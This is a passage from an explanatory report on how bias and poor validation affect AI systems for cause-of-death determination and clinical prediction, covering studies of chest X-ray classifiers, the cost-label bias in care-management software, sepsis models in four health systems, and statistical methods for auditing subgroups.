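| Mexico City, Mexico | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Pemba, Tanzania | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The adjustment improved the estimate at five sites but worsened it at Pemba, where it was already the least accurate. This is probably because Pemba's mix of causes differs most from the others, so correcting towards their average moved the estimate in the wrong direction. The average over all six sites still rose from 0.73 to 0.77, so anyone who saw only that figure would have missed the decline at Pemba.

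The model was also more accurate when the interviewer wrote more, scoring 49.4% on accounts of up to 250 characters and 63.2% on those of more than 1,000. Some causes of death may produce longer accounts, so length may not be the whole explanation. But if interviewers in one district routinely write less, the model will probably make more mistakes there, even if people die of the same causes as elsewhere.

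*AI tool targets death data gaps in poor regions* (2026) describes a larger effort, CODA, a tool that suggests interview questions as the conversation develops and proposes a cause of death with a level of confidence. Its developers are training it on deaths whose causes were confirmed by post-mortem investigation, and they planned limited trials in South Africa and Bangladesh from September 2026. Better labels should help, but families who agree to a post-mortem investigation may differ from those who refuse, so results from ordinary households will matter more than scores on the training data.

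### What a curated case library can show

Fu and colleagues' comparison of four language models comes closest to FEAT's task, because the models wrote a full analysis and conclusion for each death. The 118 cases came from a library that the Chinese government publishes as a guide for forensic examiners, and government-appointed experts had already reviewed and endorsed them. Fu and colleagues selected cases with complete documents and a range of types and difficulty, removed the original analysis and conclusion from each, and translated the rest into English. Of the 118 deaths, 58 were due to disease, 33 to injury and 27 to both.

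The two pathologists who scored the reports were strictest about reasoning in the mixed cases. DeepSeek-R1 received full marks for reasoning in 26% of these, OpenAI o3 in 15%, GPT-4o in 11% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. The accuracy of the models' conclusions did not differ significantly for any type of case. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, which an office could run on its own computers, identified the main cause in 28 of 30 cases. With so few cases, its true success rate on similar files could be from about 79% to 98%.

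Such a library can show whether a model reasons well when the evidence is complete. It is a poor basis for estimating how often the model would be wrong in an ordinary office, because the cases were chosen for variety and instructive value. Fu and colleagues write that the material contains "no overly idealized or ambiguous evidence", but ambiguous evidence is a normal part of casework. The library cases are also public, so some may have been in the models' training data, although the translation makes word-for-word recall less likely.

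In one of the 118 cases, the file reported negative toxicology results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a mark because it did not explicitly rule out poisoning. The farmer's file, by contrast, is missing the toxicology result, so a good report would have to point out that poisoning cannot be ruled out yet. A model could do well on the first task and still fail the second, and a test that uses only complete files cannot detect that failure.

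Newer models have since replaced the four that Fu and colleagues tested in June 2025, as well as GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 from the studies above. Current models would probably score higher on the same files, but the files would be no more like those of an understaffed county office.

### What the reviews find

Reviews of forensic AI describe the same shortage of testing across several centres. Miziara and Miziara also point to small collections from single centres and warn against relying on results from living patients. A program developed on surgical samples may not work on autopsy tissue, which may have decomposed or been preserved differently. Miziara and Miziara therefore counted such a program as validated for forensic use only if it had been tested on post-mortem material.

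Bugelli, Calabrò and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in forensic science*, reviewed 64 studies that used AI to estimate the time since death. This task differs from finding the cause of death, but the studies had similar weaknesses. Most used decomposing animals, especially rodents and pigs, and most tested their models only on data from the same experiment or collection. Some human studies were small (one had 63 bodies and another had 123), though one analysed blood from more than 4,800 people.

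The few studies that tested a model on an independent group generally reported lower scores, and Bugelli and colleagues consider those scores more trustworthy. Temperature and surroundings strongly affect decomposition, so a model tested only where it was built could give a misleading time of death in another climate.

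## What has been measured in clinical AI?

Clinical researchers have trained the same kind of model several times, changing only the mix of patients in the training data, and checked which patients it then diagnosed less well. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) is an early example, using chest X-rays. Such experiments are rare in forensic work.

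The main dataset had 112,120 images from 30,805 patients of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 56.5% of the images showed men. The models looked for 14 conditions, such as pneumonia and collapsed lung. Larrazabal and colleagues varied the share of women's images in training from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. They kept the amount of training data constant and gave men and women equal numbers of images for each condition, so neither factor could explain a difference in performance. They repeated the experiment with 20 random divisions of the data and tested every model on men and women separately.

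They evaluated the models by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with a disease than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

Models trained only on men did consistently worse on women, and vice versa. When one sex supplied a quarter of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than when each sex supplied half. But a model trained on equal numbers did about as well on each sex as a model trained on that sex alone. The pattern also appeared with two other network designs and in a second dataset, CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays.

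Newer models may depend less on this balance. Alloula and colleagues adapted two models, each pretrained on more than a million medical images. Balancing the additional training data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by X-ray angle or type of procedure raised average accuracy by two to three percentage points. The training method probably explains part of the difference from the 2020 result. Larrazabal and colleagues retrained the whole network, whereas Alloula and colleagues adjusted only a small part of these two models. In their experiments with smaller models, the mix of patients mattered up to ten times more when they trained the whole network.

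### Anatomy or data?

In some of these experiments, models did worse on women even when every training image showed a woman. One proposed explanation is that breast tissue casts a shadow over part of the lungs. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), this shadow can also mislead human radiologists. If the shadow were the main cause, adding more images of women would not close the gap.

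Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested the anatomical explanation on the same two datasets in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They used one image per patient, because some patients had as many as 184, and trained models on data from 0%, 50% and 100% women. For collapsed lungs, the models did better on men in the NIH data and on women in CheXpert, whatever the training mix. A purely anatomical cause should favour the same sex in both datasets.

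The researchers then cropped the bottom two fifths of every image to remove the breasts. Scores fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. Cropping also removed part of the lungs, so this test is weaker evidence than the reversal between datasets.

Weng and colleagues also trained models on one dataset and tested them on the other. For collapsed lungs, a large gap in performance between men and women appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever dataset the models were trained on. The cause may therefore lie in the test data. Software had extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports, and when a report says "no change from previous", such software can label a patient who is still ill as "no finding". The researchers found signs that these errors were more common in the NIH data, but they could not identify what caused the gap.

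Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, are one possible cause of the gap between men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models in both datasets did worse on patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain, and on patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung. The models had partly learned to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung. If drains are more common among one sex in a dataset, this shortcut could produce a gap without any anatomical cause. It also makes the models less accurate for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

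Studies that compare existing patient groups disagree on how closely a model's performance follows each group's share of the data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that performance followed share closely. Models performed better on men in three datasets and worse on the youngest and oldest patients, who were under-represented. The study did not vary the mix of patients in the training data, so the youngest and oldest patients may instead have been harder to diagnose.

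*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports different results for a model that detects enlarged hearts. The model was right for 88% of images of men and 87% of images of women. It was less accurate for patients over 60 (84%) than for younger patients (91%), although the older group was larger. X-rays taken from back to front made up only 13% of the test images, but the model found 59% of the enlarged hearts in them, compared with 46% in front-to-back images. It probably missed more in front-to-back images because that view magnifies the heart, which makes true enlargement harder to judge.

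About 5% of the test images came from Black patients, and the model's AUC for them was 0.86, the same as its overall AUC. It detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47% overall, but correctly identified only 89% of Black patients without the condition, compared with 94% overall. Whether this puts Black patients at a disadvantage depends on which does more harm, a missed diagnosis or a false alarm.

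### Past spending as a stand-in for illness

Balancing the number of patients cannot correct a label that means different things for different groups. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in software that American health systems used to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need. Tools of this type assess about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates.

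The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

The software was nevertheless good at predicting costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons for the lower spending include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. The software did not use race as an input. Training it on more records from Black patients would have led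 it to predict the same lower spending.

Obermeyer and colleagues therefore changed the label. They trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
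| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A model that predicted illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It was somewhat worse at finding high-cost patients but better at finding sick ones.

The manufacturer repeated the audit on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working towards a new version of the product, so the reduction was measured in scores on existing data, not in patients' care.

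Another widely quoted result comes from a simulation, in which the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold.

Doctors could also enrol patients with scores above the 55th percentile, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and picking patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

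The new label counts a chronic condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor can still appear healthier than they are. Similarly, a district that tests few bodies appears to have few overdoses.

### One sepsis model in four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that, contrary to what might be expected, a clinical model did better in hospitals unlike the few large ones that supply much of the training data for such models. The study tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 hospital visits. As of August 2025, 731 American hospitals used this version. To compare sites, the researchers set the alarm threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

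| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

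The model had its highest AUC at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance. The two lowest AUCs were at the university referral centres in Michigan and Oregon. Wong and colleagues suggest that the referral centres had harder cases. Sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a complicated stay. In Michigan, 39% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory.

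Performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no sign of a separate disadvantage for any group.

The good results partly depend on every site having adjusted the model to its own past patients before using it. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review, warns that a high score after local training may reflect patterns peculiar to that hospital. The alarm threshold also needs local adjustment. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases there.

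The last column of the table shows a problem that the AUC does not reflect. In a patient's first hour, the model's scores are unreliable without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. If these patients are counted as missed, the share of sepsis cases caught falls from 60% to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital with a slow laboratory would therefore benefit less from the model, even if its patients were no harder to assess.

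The sepsis label depends on medical care too. A case counted only if staff had taken a sample to look for infection and given antibiotics, so the study could not count untreated sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested another model in a health system in the north-eastern United States that included small, mostly rural critical access hospitals. The model's accuracy and how early it gave warning varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. Two hospitals that define sepsis differently could therefore report different results for the same model.

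Wong and colleagues report no separate results for rural patients, and the favourable result at MetroHealth may not extend to small hospitals. In *Geographic Validation of the SADFUL Scores for Identifying Bacteremia*, a simple score for detecting bacteria in the blood did better than other clinical scores at an academic centre but not at a regional hospital. The score is not an AI system, but the result shows that a comparison made at an academic centre may not hold elsewhere.

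As with the overdose reports, differences in case mix can make accuracy misleading. *Predictive model for daily risk alerts in sepsis patients in the ICU* reports how one model for predicting death performed on patients from a large referral hospital and on patients from MIMIC, a public database of American intensive-care records.

| Test data | Patients | Died | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner outcome | AUC |
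|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral hospital | 417 | 16% | 81.8% | 83.9% | 0.73 |
| MIMIC | 2,069 | 58% | 76.6% | 57.6% | 0.84 |

At the referral hospital, the model did slightly worse than a rule that predicts survival for everyone. In MIMIC it was less accurate but much more useful. The hospital's data gave the outcome at discharge, while the MIMIC data used a recorded date of death, which may include deaths after discharge. This could explain part of the difference in AUC.

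Such variation is common. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a review of 235 models, reports an average AUC of 0.794 on patients from outside the development data. It attributes 96% of the variation between results to real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how a model will perform at a particular hospital.

### Urban and rural children in language models

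In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to compare an urban and a rural child. The first prompt described two healthy 10-year-olds who differed only in where they lived, and asked which was more likely to develop obesity. The second gave both children the same risk factor, such as at least four hours of screen time a day and no organised physical activity. The researchers wrote such pairs of prompts for six topics, including diet, sleep and family history. They ran each prompt three times per model and took the majority answer, which could be "urban", "rural" or "equal".

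The majority answer changed between the first and second prompts in 22 of 42 comparisons, or 52.4%. This figure measures how often the answer changed when both children acquired the same risk factor, not how often it changed when "rural" replaced "urban". Some changes may be due to chance, because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time and three runs are few.

Answers about family income changed less often, in 19% of comparisons. When the risk factor was present, the models chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 cases.

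The models also differed on whether urban or rural children were at greater risk. With the risk factor present, Claude and Qwen chose the rural child on all six topics, Grok on five and Gemini on four, while DeepSeek chose the urban child on four. Qwen is made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so its answers don't fit the split described in the paper's summary, with Western models favouring "rural" and Chinese models favouring "urban". In one place the paper describes the answers of GLM, another Chinese model, as mixed, and in another as mostly urban.

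Wang and colleagues suggest that the disagreement reflects the models' training data. American and European research often links rural life to poor access to healthy food and medical care, while research from rapidly urbanising countries more often links obesity to cities. The prompts named no country, and either answer could be right depending on the country. A model that applied American patterns to a Chinese village would make the same kind of base-rate error as the city-trained model in the farmer's case.

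This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the answers without access to the training data. Later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model responds, could also have caused the differences. All the prompts were in English, which may have led the Chinese models to draw mainly on English-language sources. Wang and colleagues propose repeating the test in Chinese and comparing the answers with Chinese data on childhood obesity.

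A Chinese-language test would show whether the language of the prompt matters, but it would provide only indirect evidence about the training data. The chest X-ray researchers could change the training mix and observe the effect, whereas Wang and colleagues could change only the prompts. A developer could test the effect of the training data directly by training otherwise identical models on different proportions of text from each region and asking them the same questions.

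## How can bias be found before a system is used?

Before an office adopts a system, an auditor can run it on cases with known answers and compare its mistakes across regions, causes and kinds of record. In a full audit, the auditor compares the training files with the district the system will serve and decides in advance which subgroups to examine and what gaps between them are acceptable. The auditor also tests the system on cases from institutions that supplied no training data, reports the results for each subgroup separately, and checks the labels.

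### Comparing the files with the district

The auditor can start by comparing the training files with the district's civil death register, which doesn't require running the system. Age, sex, occupation and place of death are safer to compare than cause of death, because the causes in the register may be wrong.

Differences can hide in combinations. Suppose women make up half of both the training files and the district's deaths, and farmers make up 40% of both, but women farmers are 5% of the files and 20% of the deaths. A table of sex or occupation alone would show no difference. Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.detect*, present free software that searches every combination of the chosen characteristics for the largest gap:

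> largest gap = maximum, over all subgroups, of |share in the files − share in the population|

Here the software would find the gap of 15 percentage points. But it ranks groups by absolute difference, so large groups tend to rank higher. An occupation that accounts for 0.5% of local deaths and none of the files scores only half a percentage point, even though the model has no examples of it to learn from. The auditor should therefore also list the groups that are nearly absent from the files. The software needs the same columns in both datasets, so it cannot detect that scene reports lack detail unless someone has recorded how detailed they are.

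### Fixing subgroups and limits in advance

Nobody can test every subgroup. Matilla and colleagues cite a count of up to 5.8 billion subgroups in US census data, based on the characteristics that a Californian privacy law protects. An auditor who picks a few after seeing the results can easily choose those that make the system look good, so the auditor has to list the subgroups before seeing any results. For the farmer's district, the list might contain village deaths, poisonings, elderly people with a known illness, and files without toxicology.

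Each subgroup also needs a minimum level of performance. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist for developers to define sufficient performance in advance and name failures that rule out use regardless of average performance. For example, an office might reject any system that detects fewer than 80% of poisonings in villages, or whose detection rate is more than 10 percentage points lower in villages than in the city. Choosing these numbers requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, which statistics cannot settle.

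### Holding out whole institutions

A random split like FEAT's tests a system only on institutions that also appear in its training data. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, explain that developers must keep out of training whatever will be new in use, whether that is a patient, a device or a hospital. With FEAT's six institutions, developers could train on five, test on the sixth, and repeat until each had been left out once.

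The system must not learn from any of the held-out institution's cases. For FEAT, that would mean also excluding them from the archive of past opinions from which it retrieves examples. Developers who adjust the system after seeing the result need a new, unused set of cases, because the original set no longer provides an independent test.

Six institutions are still very few. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 brain-wave segments from 30 people count as only 30 observations if the aim is to predict performance on a new person. By the same reasoning, FEAT's 1,009 test cases would provide only six observations of how it performs at an unfamiliar institution.

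### Which measure answers which question

Suppose an auditor runs a system on 1,000 village deaths, of which 100 are poisonings. The system flags 80 of the poisonings and 45 of the other 900 deaths.

| Measure | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (80%) | How many of the true poisonings did the system find? | Ignores false alarms |
| False positive rate (5%) | How many of the other deaths did it wrongly flag? | Ignores missed poisonings |
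| Calibration | Do the system's probabilities match how often poisoning occurs? | A system that gives every death the local base rate passes |
| Macro F1 | Does the system do well on every cause, including rare ones? | Does not identify the failing cause, and changes with case mix |

The last weakness matters when an auditor compares places. If the same system were used on 1,000 deaths that included only 20 poisonings, and its sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same, its F1 for poisoning would fall from 0.71 to 0.38. Macro F1 is useful for comparing two systems on the same files, but sensitivity and false positive rate are better for comparing a city with a village.

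The right measure also depends on how people use the output. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) prioritizes missed cases for sepsis alerts and for planning care after discharge. For predicted risk of death in hospital, it prioritizes calibration, because doctors use the number itself when they discuss treatment with families. In a mortuary, a flag that triggers a blood test should have high sensitivity, since a false alarm leads to only one extra test. If the examiner reads a probability instead, calibration matters more.

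Developers rarely publish results broken down by demographic group. According to a review that Bissoto and colleagues cite, fewer than 19% of AI medical devices approved in the United States came with results by age group, and fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity.

### The problem of small numbers

Sensitivity is calculated only from true poisonings, so in a test with 200 village deaths, it may be based on just 20 cases. If the system finds 16 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. (The method used to calculate this interval captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests.) If the system finds 160 of 200 poisonings, its measured sensitivity is also 80%, but the interval is about 74% to 85%.

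These figures use Wilson's formula. The simpler textbook formula, the Wald interval, can mislead when cases are few. If the system found all 20 poisonings, the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would run from 84% to 100%. In simulations of a different subgroup measure, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that 95% Wald intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 cases and 95.6% with 200.

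Small numbers also make it easy to overlook a real gap. Suppose the system finds 180 of 200 urban poisonings (90%) and 16 of 20 rural ones (80%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time, so the difference is not significant by the usual 5% standard. If the system found 160 of 200 rural poisonings, the gap would be the same size, but chance alone would produce one at least that large only about 0.5% of the time.

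*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows that a test can miss a gap when the group is small. It planted the same gap in groups of different sizes, and the test detected it in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a group "unresolved" when the test finds nothing, and looking for other evidence, such as which features the system uses and what the documented practice is. In a small county, an auditor could at least check whether the office routinely orders toxicology. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives a method that auditors can use before collecting any cases to calculate the smallest detectable disparity for a group of a given size.

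Showing that two groups are equal for practical purposes takes far more data, because the whole confidence interval for the difference has to fit inside a limit chosen in advance. With a limit of 10 percentage points and a sensitivity of about 85% in both places, that takes about 100 poisonings from each, even if the two measured results are identical. For an 80% chance of showing this, it takes about 270 from each. If one village death in ten is a poisoning, the auditor needs about 2,700 village files to find that many, nearly three times as many files as in FEAT's entire test set.

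### Borrowing information from related groups

Auditors often drop small groups or merge them into "Other", which hides them. They can instead estimate all the groups together, so that each small group's estimate also draws on results from similar groups. Suppose a system detects 60% of the 20 poisonings in one county, and its average detection rate across similar counties is 84%. If true detection rates differ between counties about as much as chance alone would shift a rate based on 20 cases, a typical pooling formula weights the two figures equally and estimates 72% for the county.

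*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that its structured regression method gives reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *Model-based metrics* (2021) also found much narrower intervals for small groups, and often better accuracy, but cautions that there is "no substitute for better data".

Pooling gives worse estimates for groups that really are unusual. If the county's true sensitivity is 60%, pooling has hidden half of the shortfall. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school assessments, found that a standard pooling method pulled small groups towards the average and gave intervals that were too narrow. An auditor should therefore publish the raw result and the number of cases beside any pooled estimate.

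### The cost of testing many subgroups

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false finding. If an auditor tests 20 independent subgroups that have no real gaps, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 64%. Across FEAT's 90 combinations of institution and cause, chance alone would produce about four or five such results on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 subgroups a p-value must fall below 0.25% instead of 5%. This makes false findings less likely, but it can also miss real gaps. If a system finds 160 of 200 poisonings in one group and 180 of 200 in another, the difference has a p-value of 0.5% and would no longer count as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. With either method, testing fewer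 subgroups makes real gaps easier to detect.

### Finding groups that nobody named

A prepared list covers only characteristics that someone thought of and recorded. In their October 2026 paper, Bissoto and colleagues tested a way to find others, using the model for enlarged hearts described earlier and 223,228 chest X-rays. The procedure has five steps:

1. CLIP, a general-purpose image model, converts each X-ray into a list of numbers that represents its appearance, and a standard technique shortens the list.
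2. The procedure adds the heart model's own score for that X-ray.
3. A clustering program sorts 22,263 images into 15 groups with similar appearance and scores. It does not use the true diagnoses.
4. The program assigns 22,281 fresh test images to the same groups, and the researchers measure the heart model's performance in each.
5. The researchers compare each group's recorded characteristics, such as age, other illnesses and X-ray view, with those of all other images, to find out what its members have in common.

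The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to about 95% across groups based on recorded characteristics. Its sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups, compared with 39% to 60% across the recorded ones. The model detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in a group with many heavy men. Accuracy was poor in another group, where many patients had pacemakers.

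Part of this spread comes from the method, because the clustering uses the model's scores and can group high-scoring images together. Such a group will, almost by definition, have high sensitivity and many false alarms. The least accurate group fits this pattern. In it, the model detected 98% of enlarged hearts but correctly ruled them out in only 2% of the other images. Its AUC was also low, at 0.67, but it was the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining images.

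To guard against chance findings, the researchers formed the groups using one set of images and measured performance on another, used Wilson intervals, and applied the Bonferroni correction. Accuracy still differed significantly in 11 of the 15 groups, and sensitivity in seven.

They also tested the procedure on a known answer by adding two artificial marks to the X-rays, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag. In the training data, each mark appeared on 80% of images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others. Without any information about the marks, the procedure separated the images into all four combinations of marks and revealed gaps that an analysis of one mark alone missed. The marks were deliberately strong clues, so the procedure might miss subtler ones.

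A statistically real group can still be hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a model trained on biomedical data, the performance gaps were similar but the groups were different, and four of the 15 now had links to lung disease. Some groups matched no recorded characteristic at all. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model that does badly on a discovered group often does not do badly on the whole category the group seems to represent. The pacemaker group, for instance, did not contain every patient with a pacemaker. An auditor should treat such a group as a lead, then collect a complete set of matching cases and test the model on them.

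The same steps could be applied to death files by replacing CLIP with a text model. Some groups would probably reflect an office's house style, and others might consist of files with an empty toxicology section.

### Testing the KAISEN audit tool

An audit can fail without anyone noticing. In July 2026 Roy and colleagues tested their own tool on computer-generated patients, so they would know where the bias was. They created 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and recorded 15 characteristics, including income, race and rural residence. They measured bias as the largest difference between groups in either sensitivity or false positive rate. The last three rows of the table count runs, with three sets of patients for each disease.

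| Phase | What the tool does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Sorts patients and flags groups that are too small | The smallest groups by race and insurance had about three positive cases |
| Measurement | Tests each characteristic for a gap | Income gaps were significant in all 16 diseases, age and sex gaps in none |
| Diagnosis | Suggests whether the model or the labels caused the gap | Correct in all 144 controlled cases |
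| Correction | Adjusts the model's outputs separately for each group | Separate decision thresholds reduced the gap in 48 of 48 runs, recalibration in 19 |
| Monitoring | Watches for a widening gap over time | Caught 40 of 48 planted changes at the middle setting, with 27 false alarms |

The result for age shows why a finding of "not significant" should be reported with the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. The average gap was 0.11, but the researchers estimated that the test could reliably detect only gaps above 0.33. For race and insurance combined, the estimate was 1.02, larger than any possible gap. These estimates are rough, since the gaps for disability were significant in all 16 diseases despite being about half the estimated minimum. They are still much more informative than "no significant difference" alone.

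The diagnosis phase performed badly when its assumptions did not hold. It looks for features that stand in for group membership, and a person has to specify which ones to examine. When the researchers specified unrelated features, it identified none of 48 biased models. In 36 runs it reported no material disparity, and in the other 12 it named the labels as the cause. Nothing in its output revealed the mistake. In another test, both the model and the labels were at fault in every run, but the tool could return only one cause.

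The monitoring errors depended strongly on which set of patients the researchers used. One set produced all 27 false alarms and another produced seven of the eight misses, so an alarm threshold tuned in one population may not suit another. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data cannot show how much bias exists in real hospitals, so their results are more useful as a list of ways an audit that finds no bias can be wrong.

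### When the answer key is wrong

All these measures assume correct labels, so the auditor should recheck a sample of labels from each subgroup. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) did this for software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports. When the software returned "no finding", it was right only 64.1% of the time, and its labels were least accurate for the oldest patients. Swapping training data between offices, as in the American suicide study, can suggest that labels are inconsistent but cannot show which office is right.

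Faulty labels can make a performance gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) compared a model's outlines of breast tumours with two sets of reference outlines, one drawn by software and one by expert radiologists. The gap between age groups was 40% larger when the model was scored against the software's outlines.

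*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that faulty labels can make a model's fairness gap look larger or smaller than it is. In a test on face photographs with deliberately corrupted labels, the gap appeared to be 11.4 points at 50% corruption but was actually 5.5. At 75%, it appeared to be 10.0 points but was actually 17.0. A developer who trusted the faulty labels would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer.

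Bad labels in an audit can also make the system worse, because developers often use test results to choose the score at which a model raises a flag. Stanley, Mehta and Roschewitz (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, simulated mislabelled mammograms in one group of patients. The model's sensitivity for that group was 89.8% when they chose the threshold with correct labels and 51.8% with the faulty ones.

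### What an independent standard requires

Rechecking case records cannot reveal a poisoning that nobody tested for, and a system that repeats such an error is still scored as correct, as in the earlier toxicology example. The auditor needs evidence from outside the records, and it must cover deaths recorded as natural. In Norway, only 16% of natural deaths with a psychiatric diagnosis led to an autopsy, and *Psychoactive substances in natural and unnatural deaths in Norway and Sweden* warns that some of the deaths without an autopsy may have been poisonings.

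*Countywide burden, pathology, and genetics of lethal hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (Haghighat, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) describes a San Francisco study that comes close to what is needed. The study covered deaths outside hospital that looked like sudden cardiac deaths. From February 2011 to March 2014, it included all 525 such deaths reported to the medical examiner. It then added 497 more by September 2022, taking every case on roughly every third day, according to one examiner's call schedule. The schedule did not depend on how suspicious a death looked, so it worked much like a random draw.

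In *Heritable Burden of Community Sudden Death by Autopsy and Molecular Phenotyping* (Tseng, Salazar and colleagues, 2024), each body had a full autopsy with microscopic examination of tissue. Everyone aged 75 or under had toxicology tests, as did older people whose autopsy revealed no obvious cause. A committee of specialists then decided each cause of death from these findings and the medical records.

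Only 558 of the 1,022 deaths (54.6%) turned out to be from a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. *The role of contributing factors, triggers, and prodromal symptoms*, a review, reports that 71 of the first 525 deaths (13.5%) were drug overdoses. The study had already excluded deaths where the scene showed signs of drug use, so an investigator without a laboratory could easily have missed these overdoses.

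A similar study of village deaths would be expensive. Suppose an auditor drew 200 deaths at random from those that a rural office had recorded as natural, and 14 proved to be poisonings. The auditor would estimate that 7% of the office's recorded natural deaths were missed poisonings, with an interval of about 4% to 11%. At the American prices given earlier, the autopsies would cost $0.8 million to $1.6 million, more than the average office's annual budget. Fourteen poisonings would also be too few to measure a system's sensitivity well.

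An auditor can make better use of the money by sampling some deaths at a higher rate than others. Researchers who tested bodies for COVID-19 in Lusaka, Zambia, enrolled one in three deaths from the community but every eligible death from health facilities, up to a daily limit, and then adjusted the totals for those ratios (*What is the prevalence of COVID-19 detection by PCR among deceased individuals*). An auditor could test a larger share of deaths with ambiguous findings, such as heavy lungs, and give each a smaller weight in the final estimate. Every death still needs some chance of selection, or the audit will again miss poisonings that nobody suspected.

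Cheaper tests may also be enough for some questions. *Enhanced autopsy triage (EA-Triage) in drug-related deaths* found that rapid toxicology combined with a CT scan agreed with a full autopsy on the cause of death in 71 of 72 drug-related cases without suspicious circumstances. Because all 72 were drug-related, the result does not show how well the combination would work on a random sample.

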